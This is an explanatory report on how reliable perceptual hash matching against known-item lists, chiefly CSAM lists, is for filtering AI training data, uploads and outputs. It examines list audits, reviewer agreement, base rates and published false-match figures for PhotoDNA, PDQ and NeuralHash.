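# How far hash matching against known items can be trusted for filtering AI training data and screening model outputs

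## How hash matching against known items works

Hash matching finds copies of files that someone has already identified. A program computes a short string of digits from a file, called its hash or fingerprint, and compares it with a hash list, which contains the fingerprints of items that reviewers have judged to belong to a prohibited category. The category is most often child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though similar lists exist for terrorist propaganda and for intimate images shared without consent. Online platforms have relied on hash matching for more than fifteen years. AI developers now use it to clean training sets, check user uploads and screen model outputs.

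Hash matching has a narrow purpose, which Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes as limiting the redistribution of content, meaning content that has already circulated. The fingerprint covers the whole picture and carries no information about what the picture shows. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a primer from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

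### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

Identical files always have the same cryptographic hash, but changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely, so comparing two hashes shows only whether the files are identical. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) accordingly recognise a cryptographic match only where the two hashes are identical. False matches are very rare, so files with identical hashes can be treated as the same.

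Resizing a photograph or saving it in another format changes its cryptographic hash. *PhotoDNA*, a note from the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), explains that the picture may look exactly the same to a viewer even though its hash no longer matches the original's. Images change in this way constantly as they pass between phones, websites and messaging services.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits an image. It can therefore match ordinary copies, but someone has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and unrelated images can also have similar hashes. Perceptual and cryptographic hashes are both still in use, sometimes together. In 2022, Ofcom reported that StopNCII, a UK service through which adults can have platforms look for their intimate images, used a perceptual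 hash for pictures and a cryptographic one for videos.

### The steps of a match

Most perceptual hash functions follow the same sequence. The program first standardises the image, usually by turning it grey and shrinking it to a fixed size, so that large and small copies start from almost the same grid of pixels. It then computes the fingerprint from that grid. In Ofcom's worked example, the program divides the picture into a five-by-five grid of squares and gives each square a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all the squares. The digits, read row by row, form the fingerprint 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Some functions instead break the picture down into waves of light and dark and record their strengths, and others pass it through a neural network.

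Next the program measures the distance between the new fingerprint and each fingerprint on the list. For strings of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Functions whose fingerprints consist of larger numbers use other measures, such as the straight-line distance between two points. Finally, the program compares each distance with a threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. In symbols, with *H* for the hash function, *L* for the hash list, *d* for distance and *t* for the threshold, an image *x* matches if *d*(*H*(*x*), *h*) ≤ *t* for at least one *h* in *L*.

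A toy example with 16-bit fingerprints and a threshold of 3 shows the mechanism at work.

| Image | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the listed item |
|---|---|---|
| Listed item | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | – |
| Resized copy of it | 1011 0110 1100 0100 | 2 |
| Unrelated photograph | 0011 1011 0101 1100 | 7 |

The program flags the resized copy, since 2 is within the threshold, and lets the unrelated photograph through. If the operator lowers the threshold to 1, the program lets the copy through too, which is a missed copy. If the operator raises it to 7, the program flags the unrelated photograph, which is a false match. Any threshold from 2 to 6 sorts these two images correctly, but real images are harder to separate. Suppose there is also a poorer copy at distance 5 and an unrelated picture at distance 4. No threshold sorts all four images correctly, because any threshold high enough to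 catch the poorer copy also flags the unrelated picture.

The risk of a false match grows quickly as the threshold loosens. If each bit of an unrelated image's 16-bit fingerprint were equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, all 65,536 possible fingerprints would be equally likely. Of these, 17 are within 1 bit of the listed item's fingerprint, 697 within 3 bits and 26,333 within 7. The chance that an unrelated image matches the listed item (the false-match rate per comparison) would therefore be 0.03% at a threshold of 1 bit, 1.1% at 3 and 40% at 7. Longer fingerprints would make false matches much rarer under the same assumption. With 256 bits and a threshold of 48, which is the same proportion as 3 out of 16, the chance would be below one in 10²⁰.

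The fingerprints of real images are not random like coin tosses. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that the fingerprints of human faces cluster together, so false matches occur far sooner than the fingerprint's length would suggest. They also found the trade-off from the toy example in a deployed function, where a looser threshold led to fewer missed copies but more false matches. According to Ofcom, nobody has yet produced a perceptual hash function free of both errors, and the right threshold depends on which error does more harm in a given setting.

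### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Three perceptual hash functions come up again and again in the public evidence.

PhotoDNA is the oldest of them. Microsoft (2009) announced it as the work of Microsoft Research and Hany Farid, then a computer science professor at Dartmouth College. According to Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013), the program converts an image to black and white at a uniform size, divides it into squares and assigns each square a number for its shading. The full fingerprint is 1,152 bits long. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and hundreds of technology companies use PhotoDNA, which Microsoft provides free to organisations that qualify. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm.

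Facebook, now Meta, developed PDQ and released it as open-source software in August 2019. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019) presented it as a tool Facebook already used on its own platform and as a common format for companies to exchange fingerprints. PDQ produces a 256-bit fingerprint and a quality score that indicates when an image has too few features for the fingerprint to be useful.

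Apple's NeuralHash function, made public in 2021, uses a neural network to produce a fingerprint of only 96 bits. Apple planned to use it to check photos on users' devices as they were uploaded to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that the function remains on Apple devices for a purpose the company has not disclosed.

Speed matters for all of these. The requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008 for a hash function for this work included analysing an image in under two milliseconds, or more than 500 images a second. Short fingerprints make that speed possible and let a company search for illegal images without keeping any.

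### Who keeps the lists

Hash matching requires a list of hashes of known items to compare against. In the United States the main list keeper is NCMEC, a private non-profit organisation that also receives companies' reports of CSAM. Its list dates from 2003 and, according to Ofcom, held more than 5 million hashes in 2021, including 1.4 million that NCMEC added that year. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had more than a million at the end of 2021. Both figures are now old. Companies generally obtain the lists under contract, and the IWF also offers small businesses a ready-made matching tool called *Image Intercept*.

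Ofcom's *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services*, which preceded the final code of February 2025, sets out what the keeper of a hash list should do. The keeper should have people with the right expertise assess each item before its fingerprint is added, update the list regularly, review suspected mistakes and remove them, and secure the list against interference. Lists for other categories of content can work differently. StopNCII computes the fingerprint on the user's own device and never receives the image, so nobody there can check the image before its fingerprint is listed. Ofcom asks providers to review the content the first time such an unverified hash produces a match.

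Possessing CSAM is a crime in many countries, with narrow exceptions for the police and for bodies such as NCMEC. An outside researcher who has a list of CSAM hashes therefore cannot check whether a given entry is correct, or how many real copies a hash function would catch. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel approached organisations with access to CSAM but had received no positive response by the time they submitted their paper, so they ran their tests on public photographs of celebrities. Public measurements tend to use substitutes like these, and only a handful of institutions could establish how well the results apply to real CSAM.

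The same restriction makes it hard to change hash functions. Ofcom warns that a fingerprint from one function cannot be converted into one from another, so a keeper who no longer has the original images would have to build a new list from scratch. The fingerprints also need protection. Microsoft states that nobody can recreate an image from a PhotoDNA hash, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite later research that partly did so.

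### Where an AI developer applies matching

An AI developer can use a hash matcher in three places. The earliest is the training data. Before training an image model, the developer computes a fingerprint for every picture in the collection and removes any that match a known item. This happens in bulk, with no user waiting. A false match at this stage usually removes one harmless picture from a very large collection.

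The second place is user uploads, such as a photograph that someone attaches to a prompt or asks a model to edit. This use is the closest to what platforms have done with PhotoDNA for years. A match may lead to a closed account or a report to NCMEC, so a false match can seriously harm an innocent person. The third place is the model's output, which the developer can check before the user sees it. A newly generated image will seldom be a near-copy of anything on a list. For new material, meaning prohibited content that is on no hash list, developers use classifiers, which are trained models that score how likely an item is to belong to a category, even if they have not seen that item before.

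UK rules already address hash matching for CSAM and intimate images. Ofcom's CSAM code asks the providers in its scope to use perceptual hash matching to detect CSAM among images that users generate on, upload to or share on a service where other people may encounter them. IWF's *Online Safety Act* gives 17 March 2025 as the date from which regulated services had to act. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* gives 30 September 2026 as the start date for a later, parallel measure on intimate images. These codes cover what people may encounter on a service, which does not include a private training set. The CSAM code's definition of perceptual hash matching also excludes technology that compares similarity through machine learning, which would seem to rule out functions like NeuralHash.

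### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision and recall measure how well any such filter performs. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually prohibited, and recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter flags. The base rate is the share of all screened items that are prohibited, so it describes the material rather than the filter.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
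| Prohibited | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not prohibited | 30 | 999,870 | 999,900 |
| Total | 120 | 999,880 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The base rate is 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

Tightening the threshold normally raises precision and lowers recall. Under Ofcom's code, each provider chooses the balance between the two, but should keep a written record of how it made the choice and review it at least every six months. The factors to weigh include how common CSAM is on the service and what proportion of detected content is a false match.

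Precision depends on how common the prohibited material is. If the same filter is run on a million images of which only 10 are prohibited, it will flag 9 of those along with about 30 harmless ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision has dropped to 23%, although neither the hash function nor the threshold has changed. A precision figure from one service is therefore a poor guide to precision at another service with a different base rate.

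Measuring recall requires knowing how many prohibited items there were. Suppose that 100 of the 999,870 unflagged images in the table's "not prohibited" row were in fact new prohibited material. Precision stays at 75%, but recall over all prohibited items falls to 90 out of 200, or 45%. The filter could find every copy of every listed item and still miss those 100, because the list has no fingerprints for them.

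## What a match proves, and what the absence of a match proves

A match establishes only that two fingerprints differ by no more than the threshold. Deleting a file or reporting its owner on that basis takes an argument with four premises:

1. Reviewers judged the listed item correctly.
2. Close fingerprints mean that the new file is a copy of the listed item.
3. The copy has the same status as the original.
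4. The operator should remove or report any file with that status.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A better hash function makes it safer to conclude that a file is a copy, but not to conclude any of the other three.

### Errors on the list

If a reviewer clicks the wrong button and adds a lawful holiday photograph to a hash list, every company that uses the list will flag copies of that photograph, even though the matching software is working as intended. For *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) interviewed 14 experts who review harmful material. One of them, a police reviewer, mentioned colleagues who click on the wrong picture, and he saw this as a reason to have three people check each item.

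NCMEC's list is the only CSAM list for which a full audit appears to be public. In 2023 NCMEC had Concentrix, a content moderation company, review all 538,922 unique items on the list (213,037 images and 325,885 videos). Nine moderators did the work between 16 October and 8 December. Each item received two separate reviews, in which a moderator agreed or disagreed with NCMEC's view that it met the US federal definition of child pornography. Concentrix (2024) reported 59 exceptions, about one item in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime that fell outside it, and two were damaged videos that would not play. In the other two, the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

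This is good evidence that gross mistakes are rare on NCMEC's list. It is weaker evidence about borderline items, because the moderators knew what NCMEC had decided and worked fast. Nine people did more than a million reviews in eight weeks, or about 3,000 each per working day. They spent 40 to 65% of their working week reviewing, which on an eight-hour day leaves four to six seconds per item, and most items were videos. That may be long enough to recognise the abuse of a small child, but it is hardly long enough to decide whether someone is 17 or 19. Concentrix donated the audit, worth $300,000, and used NCMEC's own review system and protocols, according to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). NCMEC gave no direction once the reviewing had begun.

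The list has changed since then. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025. That figure is not directly comparable with the 538,922 audited items, because one picture can have several hashes and NCMEC also runs platforms through which companies and selected charities contribute their own, as one of its staff explained in an interview on Google's safety site. NCMEC's analysts review an item at least three times before adding it to the list, but no audit of the entries added since 2023 appears to be public.

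The error rate per entry can also differ greatly from the error rate per match. Concentrix found roughly one mistake per 10,000 entries. Suppose a list of that size has one mistake, and each of the 9,999 correct entries produces 10 matches a year, for a total of 99,990 correct matches. If the mistaken entry is a popular lawful picture that produces 10,000 matches that year, about 9% of all matches are wrong. An operator who sees one entry match unusually often therefore has a reason to check it.

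No comparable count of errors appears to be public for the CSAM lists of the IWF, INTERPOL, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection or the Dutch National Police. Nor does one appear to be public for the terrorist-content list of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, for StopNCII, or for Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people whose explicit images date from before they turned 18. The IWF comes closest to providing one. Outside experts led by a retired judge inspect its hotline every two years, according to IWF's *Audits and inspections*. In November 2022, four inspectors spent two days there, and their remit included checking whether decisions on hashed images were consistent. They were satisfied, but IWF's *Inspection Report 2022* contains no error rate for the list. It does report that the IWF's own quality checkers intervened in 8 to 10% of decisions, mostly over technical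 errors.

### How far experts agree

Practice varies a good deal from one list to another. Rottier and colleagues describe five databases, which they keep anonymous.

| Database | Reviews before listing | Can reviewers see earlier votes? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three that agree | No | 2–10 million |
| B | No fixed procedure; members add hashes directly | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 500,000 |
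| D | One or more, depending on the content | In some workflows | 2–10 million |
| E | Two (formerly three) | Yes | Over 10 million |

To test how seeing earlier votes affects agreement, Rottier and colleagues had two Dutch police specialists review 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already classified. The two agreed on 89.4% of files when they could not see earlier votes and on 97.1% when they could. Two people who put most files in the same category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this using the formula (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.670 without the earlier votes and 0.893 with them. Reviewers who can see a colleague's verdict may simply follow it, which may also have happened in the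 Concentrix audit.

Even though reviewers could see earlier votes, at least one of the three dissented on about 8% of files. Rottier and colleagues discuss this as a possible false positive rate, which seems too strong. A split vote does not show that the item was lawful, and a database that requires three matching votes would not have listed it. The police had also chosen the sample for its range of ages and severity. The 8% is how often experts disagreed about the material they reviewed, whereas Concentrix's 0.01% is the share of errors that remained after NCMEC's reviewers had agreed.

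### Harmless pictures from an abusive series

In a focus group afterwards, the most common reason for disagreement was that one reviewer had recognised a picture as part of a known series and the other had not. Under Dutch case law, a whole series can count as CSAM if at least one item in it contains explicit child sexual abuse, so a list can correctly include a picture that looks neutral on its own. If a copy turns up on a platform, the match is correct, but a moderator who opens the file may see nothing wrong and record a false match. Such a match proves that the picture belongs to a known abusive series, but not that the picture itself shows abuse.

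In October 2025 the IWF began grading some images as "exploitative", a separate category that includes lawful pictures of a child who also appears in abuse imagery. *Our Methodology and Data Standards* reports more than 72,000 images in the category after just over two months. The IWF has used the category only internally so far but intends to share it with companies. A company that receives hashes of both illegal and exploitative images will need to know which kind a file has matched, because a match with an exploitative image may justify removal under the company's own rules but doesn't show that the file is illegal.

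### From a close fingerprint to a decision

Close fingerprints are good evidence of copying only if the picture has enough detail to fingerprint. In the five-by-five brightness grid from Ofcom's example, a white page with one small dark mark would have 24 squares brighter than the average and one darker, so its fingerprint would have 24 digits of one kind and one of the other. This is true wherever the mark is and whatever it depicts, so the fingerprints of any two such pages differ by at most two digits. A nearly blank item on a list would therefore match many innocent files, even if reviewers had judged the item correctly, which is why a quality score like PDQ's is useful.

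Detailed pictures can also match by accident under a perceptual hash, and Leblanc-Albarel (2026) found such cases in both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. A company may struggle to measure that risk. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complain that the makers of child-safety detection tools publish little standard documentation of how well the tools work. They suggest that developers could submit their tools for testing on a secure set held by NCMEC or the IWF, so that nobody else would need to possess the images.

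An image can match because it is a real copy, yet lack whatever made the original illegal. For example, investigators may black out the child in an abuse image and publish the rest in the hope that someone will recognise the room. If the blacked-out area is small, most of the image is unchanged and its fingerprint may well stay within the threshold. The hash function gives that area no more weight than the background, although the picture's legal status depends on it.

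The reverse can happen with captions. The Dutch reviewers described otherwise neutral pictures that embedded text had turned into CSAM, although one reviewer was unsure whether text alone was legally sufficient. If such a picture is added to a list, the original photograph without the caption may match it as a near-copy, even though it could be an ordinary family snapshot. In both cases someone has to look at the flagged file itself, because a match does not show that it has the same status as the listed item.

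An operator who finds an exact copy of a correctly listed item still has to decide what to do, partly because the law differs between countries. Concentrix counted five cartoons as exceptions because they fell outside the US federal definition, whereas the IWF's list includes 8,988 "prohibited" items, a UK legal category for non-photographic images such as cartoons and drawings. A match also doesn't show why somebody has the file, because an abuser and a person who forwards the picture in outrage would produce the same match.

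In the United States, police and NCMEC may open a reported file without a warrant if someone at the platform has already viewed it, as Techdirt explains. If the company reports a match without opening the file, investigators may need a warrant to view it. The reporting form lets the company indicate which files it has reviewed.

### What "no match" leaves open

When a file matches nothing, the operator learns that the search found no near-copy on that list on that day. The file may be lawful, or it may be an abuse image that nobody has reported or that is on another organisation's list. Some abuse images also fall outside a list's criteria. Database C accepts only severe abuse of children under 13, so an abuse image of a 15-year-old will never be on it.

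Reviewers also tend to leave out images they are unsure of. The Dutch specialists put an image in the category "Other" when they suspected, but could not be certain, that the person was under age. One of them had gone through 120,000 images the day before and assumed they had missed something. The IWF, which assessed more than 600,000 items from the UK police's image database in 2025, graded a significant proportion as non-criminal, often because assessors could not be completely confident that the person was a child. This caution keeps lawful pictures off the lists, but it must also exclude some illegal ones.

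The best recent figure for how much material is new comes from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that take reports of CSAM. Its members exchanged 4,781,125 records of suspected CSAM in 2025, of which 28% were new content that an analyst had to review, according to INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026). INHOPE's *Annual Report 2024* defines "new" as matching no existing record in the network's own exchange system. The share that a company's matcher could not have found might be higher or lower than 28%, because some of the new files may already have been on NCMEC's or the IWF's list, and some files already in INHOPE's system may not have been on any list that companies use.

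Earlier figures are too inconsistent to support reading a trend into this number. *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, from the Hungarian media regulator NMHH, gives 689,523 new items out of 785,322 for 2023 (88%) and 929,733 out of 2,497,438 for 2024 (37%). The count of new items rose, but the total more than tripled. However, INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* gives a 2024 total of only 1,055,210, and the same 929,733 new items would be 88% of that.

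Other organisations count different things. IWF's *All-time hash data* reports that its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 and added 317,101 of them, or 62%, to the list as newly identified. That share is high partly because files with an existing hash do not need assessing again, so it is a poor guide to what is circulating. The additions made up about a tenth of the 3,224,085 hashes on the list at the end of the year, which shows how quickly a list goes out of date. NCMEC found that 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were "unique", but this only means that it counted repeated files once, so a unique file may have been on a hash list for years.

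### The delay between discovery and listing

Before anyone can match an image, someone has to report it or the police have to find it in an investigation. The list keeper checks whether it already has the file, and reviewers assess it. At the IWF, the software creates the hash only after an assessor has classified the image as criminal, according to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*. Companies then have to load the updated list and, to catch files they already hold, run the search again.

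Review can take a while. Database A receives batches of up to 2 million files, and items wait in a provisional queue if they have only one or two votes or if the reviewers disagree. Database E moves images of prepubescent children up its queue so that a second reviewer sees them sooner. Images of older teenagers can wait longest, because IWF analysts must be certain that the person is under 18 and may need police intelligence about the victim's identity. The IWF notes that one such piece of intelligence can lead an analyst to remove hundreds of web addresses showing a single victim.

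No list keeper appears to publish how long it usually takes to list an item after it is discovered. INHOPE publishes timings for the related task of passing reports on. In 2025, 53% of reported web addresses reached the police within a day, down from 72% in 2024, and 23% took more than a week, up from 4%. Hotline staff log these times by hand and as a low priority, so the true delays may be shorter.

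NCMEC can recognise a file in later reports once its analysts have labelled it, but companies cannot match the file until it has passed at least three reviews and they have received its hash. This delay affects newer imagery, where speed matters most because a child may still be suffering abuse. NCMEC uses hash matching on incoming reports so that its staff can concentrate on this imagery.

### Why perfect matching would still miss material

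Let *c* be the share of prohibited files that are copies of listed items, and *r* the share of those copies that the matcher catches. The matcher then catches a share *c* × *r* of all prohibited files, which can never exceed *c*. Suppose, borrowing INHOPE's figure for illustration, that 28% of the prohibited files on a service are new, so that *c* is 72%. A matcher that catches 95% of listed copies would catch 68% of all prohibited files, and a perfect matcher would catch 72%. If the share of new files were halved to 14%, the original matcher would catch 82%.

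In practice, the list of known items seems to be the main constraint. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, a guide from NCMEC, explains that CSAM usually escapes hashing because nobody has yet detected it, confirmed it and added it to a database.

The same arithmetic shows how far the absence of a match should reassure an operator. A collection of 100 million images with a base rate of one in 10,000 contains 10,000 prohibited files. Filtering with a recall of 68% leaves about 3,200 of them, so the chance that a given image is prohibited falls from one in 10,000 before filtering to about one in 31,000 for an unmatched image. That is a real improvement, but most unmatched images are harmless chiefly because most images were harmless before filtering. Where nearly all the prohibited material is new, as with freshly generated images, *c* is close to zero and the absence of a match barely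 changes the odds.

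## False matches and missed copies when nobody interferes

Hash matching produces false matches and misses copies even when nobody tries to fool it. For years, people cited a rate of one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, but no published test supported it. A much larger test than any before it, published in 2026, found more errors of both kinds, although how many more depends on what the old figure measured.

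### A test on celebrity faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces as a substitute for CSAM. They chose faces because abuse images often contain them and many photos on phones do too. They took an equally large set of pictures without people for comparison. They ran NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on both sets, looked for pairs that matched, and judged whether a person would call the two pictures different. If they could not decide, they counted the match as correct. They had also identified at least 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates among the faces, so they could count missed copies.

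| Function and matching rule | False matches among faces | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical fingerprints only | 12 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, stricter published threshold | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, looser published threshold | 32 | 17.8% |

Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses for PhotoDNA, so both thresholds in the table come from earlier research. Neither function produced any false matches on the pictures without people.

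When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how many copies NeuralHash missed, they counted only identical fingerprints as matches. They read Apple's documents as saying that the planned system would also have accepted close ones, which would probably have lowered the miss rate. The percentage they report is also slightly off, since their printed counts (1,559 matches for 4,629 near-duplicates) give a miss rate of 66.3%. They repeated the false-match test on a newer version of NeuralHash, which Apple began shipping around the end of 2023, and again found 12 false matches among the faces and none among the other pictures.

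Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their results to Apple and Microsoft before publishing. Apple replied that it had reproduced all of them and was looking into solutions. Microsoft discussed the results with the researchers, who state that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. The measurements therefore seem sound, but it is less clear how far they apply to CSAM. The image collection consists mostly of frontal portraits in similar settings, and more than 70% of the people in it are white. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call it a starting point and accept that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower.

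### Why faces match one another

If every 96-bit fingerprint were equally likely, a researcher would have to process about 280 trillion images before expecting two to share a fingerprint. Among the faces, NeuralHash produced its first false match after about 70,000 images.

Part of the reason is that some bits take one value more often than the other. Ideally, each bit of a fingerprint is 1 for about half of all images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked this on 30,000 images from each set. For pictures without people, every one of NeuralHash's 96 bits was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 fell outside that range. If *p*ᵢ is the share of images for which bit *i* is 1, two images agree on that bit with probability *p*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)². This is 0.5 when *p*ᵢ is 0.5, and 0.68 when *p*ᵢ is 0.8. If the bits are independent, the chance that two fingerprints are identical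 is the product of these probabilities over all 96 bits.

That calculation lowers the expected 280 trillion to about 12 trillion, still far above 70,000. Most of the remaining gap must come from correlations between bits. Among faces, 14% of pairs of bits agreed clearly more or less often than independent bits would, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people. Two faces that agree on a few bits therefore tend to agree on many others.

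A perceptual hash responds largely to layout, so it can falsely match frontal portraits of different people, which share a layout of a face in the middle with hair and background around it. Other kinds of picture have the same problem. *MONET* (2026), which describes using an older function called pHash to remove duplicates from a large image collection, shows groups of unrelated pictures whose fingerprints differ by a single bit. Some of these matches were between pictures of small objects on a plain background, such as a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, and others were between pictures with horizontal stripes.

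Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise the effect as an equivalent length, the number of truly random bits that would produce as many false matches. For faces, it is about 31 bits for NeuralHash, whose fingerprint has 96 bits. For PhotoDNA, whose fingerprint has 1,152 bits, it is about 34 bits at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one. A longer fingerprint therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false matches. It also carries more information about the picture, which makes a leak more serious.

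### What "one in 50 billion" counts

The figure of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA's false matches began as a target. In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid required, among other things, that a tool wrongly label an image as child pornography no more often than that, and that it correctly recognise at least 99% of the images that were child pornography.

By 2019 the target was being used to describe PhotoDNA's performance. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) gave PhotoDNA an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". He gave no method, dataset or unit for the figure. He may have meant errors per image, because he contrasted the figure with a Facebook classifier that was wrong about one time in ten, and a classifier's errors are counted per image.

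Two years later he seemed to mean something else. In an interview with Fairbrother for *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), he agreed that the 2008 requirements had been "set up to fail" if the aim was to recognise all CSAM. He then described PhotoDNA's signatures as "distinct on the order of one to approximately 50 billion". This sounds like a rate per comparison, because distinctness is a relation between two signatures.

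In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament and the Council that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most one in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote the passage and trace the estimate to Farid's testimony, which does not describe any test.

The unit matters because a matcher compares each image with every entry on the list. If *p* is the false-match rate per comparison and the list has *M* entries, an innocent image produces *M* × *p* false matches on average, and the chance that it produces at least one is no higher than that. The two readings of the claim therefore differ by a factor of *M*. The difference hardly matters for the first test list, which Farid told Fairbrother had 12 signatures, but it is a factor of a million for a list with a million entries.

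Other very small error rates quoted in this field are measured in different units. Apple's claim of less than one in a trillion per year is about the chance of wrongly flagging a given account, which depends on much more than the hash function. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions a claim, attributed to an NCMEC study, that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is below one in a trillion. He advises caution and suspects that the number mixes measurements with mathematical assumptions.

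### A billion photographs and a million entries

Dividing the number of false pairs in the celebrity test by the number of possible pairs gives a false-match rate per comparison. Without the 4,629 near-duplicates, the collection has 197,970 images, or about 19.6 billion pairs (197,970 × 197,969 / 2). PhotoDNA's stricter threshold produced one false pair, a rate of about one in 20 billion, and its looser threshold produced 32, a rate of about one in 600 million.

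Suppose a service screens a billion face images against a list of a million entries. It makes 10¹⁵ comparisons.

| Assumed false-match rate | Innocent images that match something | False matches in a billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity test, stricter threshold | 1 in 20,000 | 51,000 |
| Celebrity test, looser threshold | 1 in 600 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 50 billion, per comparison | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 |
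| 1 in 50 billion, per image | 1 in 50 billion | 0.02 |

The old claim is within a factor of three of the stricter result if it refers to each comparison, but it is wrong by a factor of more than two million if it refers to each image.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a pool of 100 million images, PhotoDNA would falsely match 0.51% to some other image at the stricter threshold and 16.1% at the looser one. A service would see these rates only if its hash list had 100 million entries. Screening more photographs produces more false matches in total, but the rate per image rises only when the list grows. For a list of one million entries, their method gives 0.005% and 0.16%, in line with the table.

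Ordinary uploads may also produce fewer false matches than celebrity portraits do. Farid testified that Facebook received about a billion uploads a day. With a million-entry list, that would mean about 19 million false matches a year at the stricter threshold's rate and about 600 million at the looser threshold's rate. By his account, all the reports that NCMEC received in 2018 contained a little over 45 million files. Facebook's reviewers could hardly have been discarding 600 million false matches a year, so either ordinary uploads produce far fewer than portraits do, or the company used a stricter threshold or a much shorter list.

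The first explanation is plausible because the celebrity test only compared portraits with other portraits. A deployed system compares each image's hash with those of known abuse images, few of which are framed like a publicity photograph. Some lists also include neutral pictures from abusive series, and these may be an exception because they can look much like anyone's photographs of a child.

### How much one pair can support

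The estimate of 51,000 false matches is based on a single pair of photographs. If false matches occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average number in a test of this size runs from 0.025 to 5.6. The rate could therefore be anywhere from one in 770 billion to one in 3.5 billion, and the billion images could produce between 1,300 and 280,000 false matches. Even that range is probably too narrow, because each photograph appears in nearly 198,000 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The matching pair also fell only just inside the threshold, and a slightly stricter setting would have produced no false matches in this test.

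The old claim of one in 50 billion, if read as a rate per comparison, is consistent with the results at the stricter threshold. At that rate, 19.6 billion comparisons would produce 0.39 false matches on average, with about a one in three chance of at least one. But the looser threshold produced 32 pairs, about 80 times the number expected at that rate and far too many to attribute to chance.

If the claim is read as a rate per image, it fails at both thresholds. To wrongly flag only one image in 50 billion against a million-entry list, PhotoDNA would need a false-match rate of one in 5 × 10¹⁶ per comparison, which would make even one false pair among 19.6 billion extremely unlikely. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel rely on this per-image reading when they conclude that real error rates are many orders of magnitude above the claim.

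Pictures without people produced no false matches in about 20.5 billion comparisons, which rules out rates above roughly one in 7 billion, again at 95% confidence. A rate at that limit would still produce almost 150,000 false matches in the billion-image example. At the looser threshold, though, the difference between these pictures and faces is real. If they had matched falsely as often as faces did, they would have produced more than 30 false matches instead of none.

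Researchers could run a stronger test of the per-comparison claim with about 550,000 unrelated images, which form about 150 billion pairs. Finding no false match among those pairs would support the claim. The per-image claim is practically untestable, because a researcher would have to screen about 150 billion harmless images without a match.

### Safeguards beyond a single match

The harm from a false match depends on what the operator does next. Under Apple's plan, nothing would have happened to an account until it reached a threshold number of matches, which Apple's engineers put at about 30, and further checks could have followed before any report. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that such measures can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly flagged.

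A rough calculation supports Apple's claim. Twelve false pairs in 19.6 billion is one in 1.6 billion, so about one face photograph in 1,600 would falsely match something on a million-entry list. Someone with 10,000 face photographs would have six false matches on average. If false matches were independent, the chance of that person having 30 or more would be about four in a trillion, which is close to Apple's figure.

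However, this result is sensitive to its assumptions. With 20,000 photographs, the chance rises to about one in 77,000. The assumption that false matches are independent is also doubtful, because people take the same picture of a child several times in a row, and if one shot matches a listed item by accident, the others may too.

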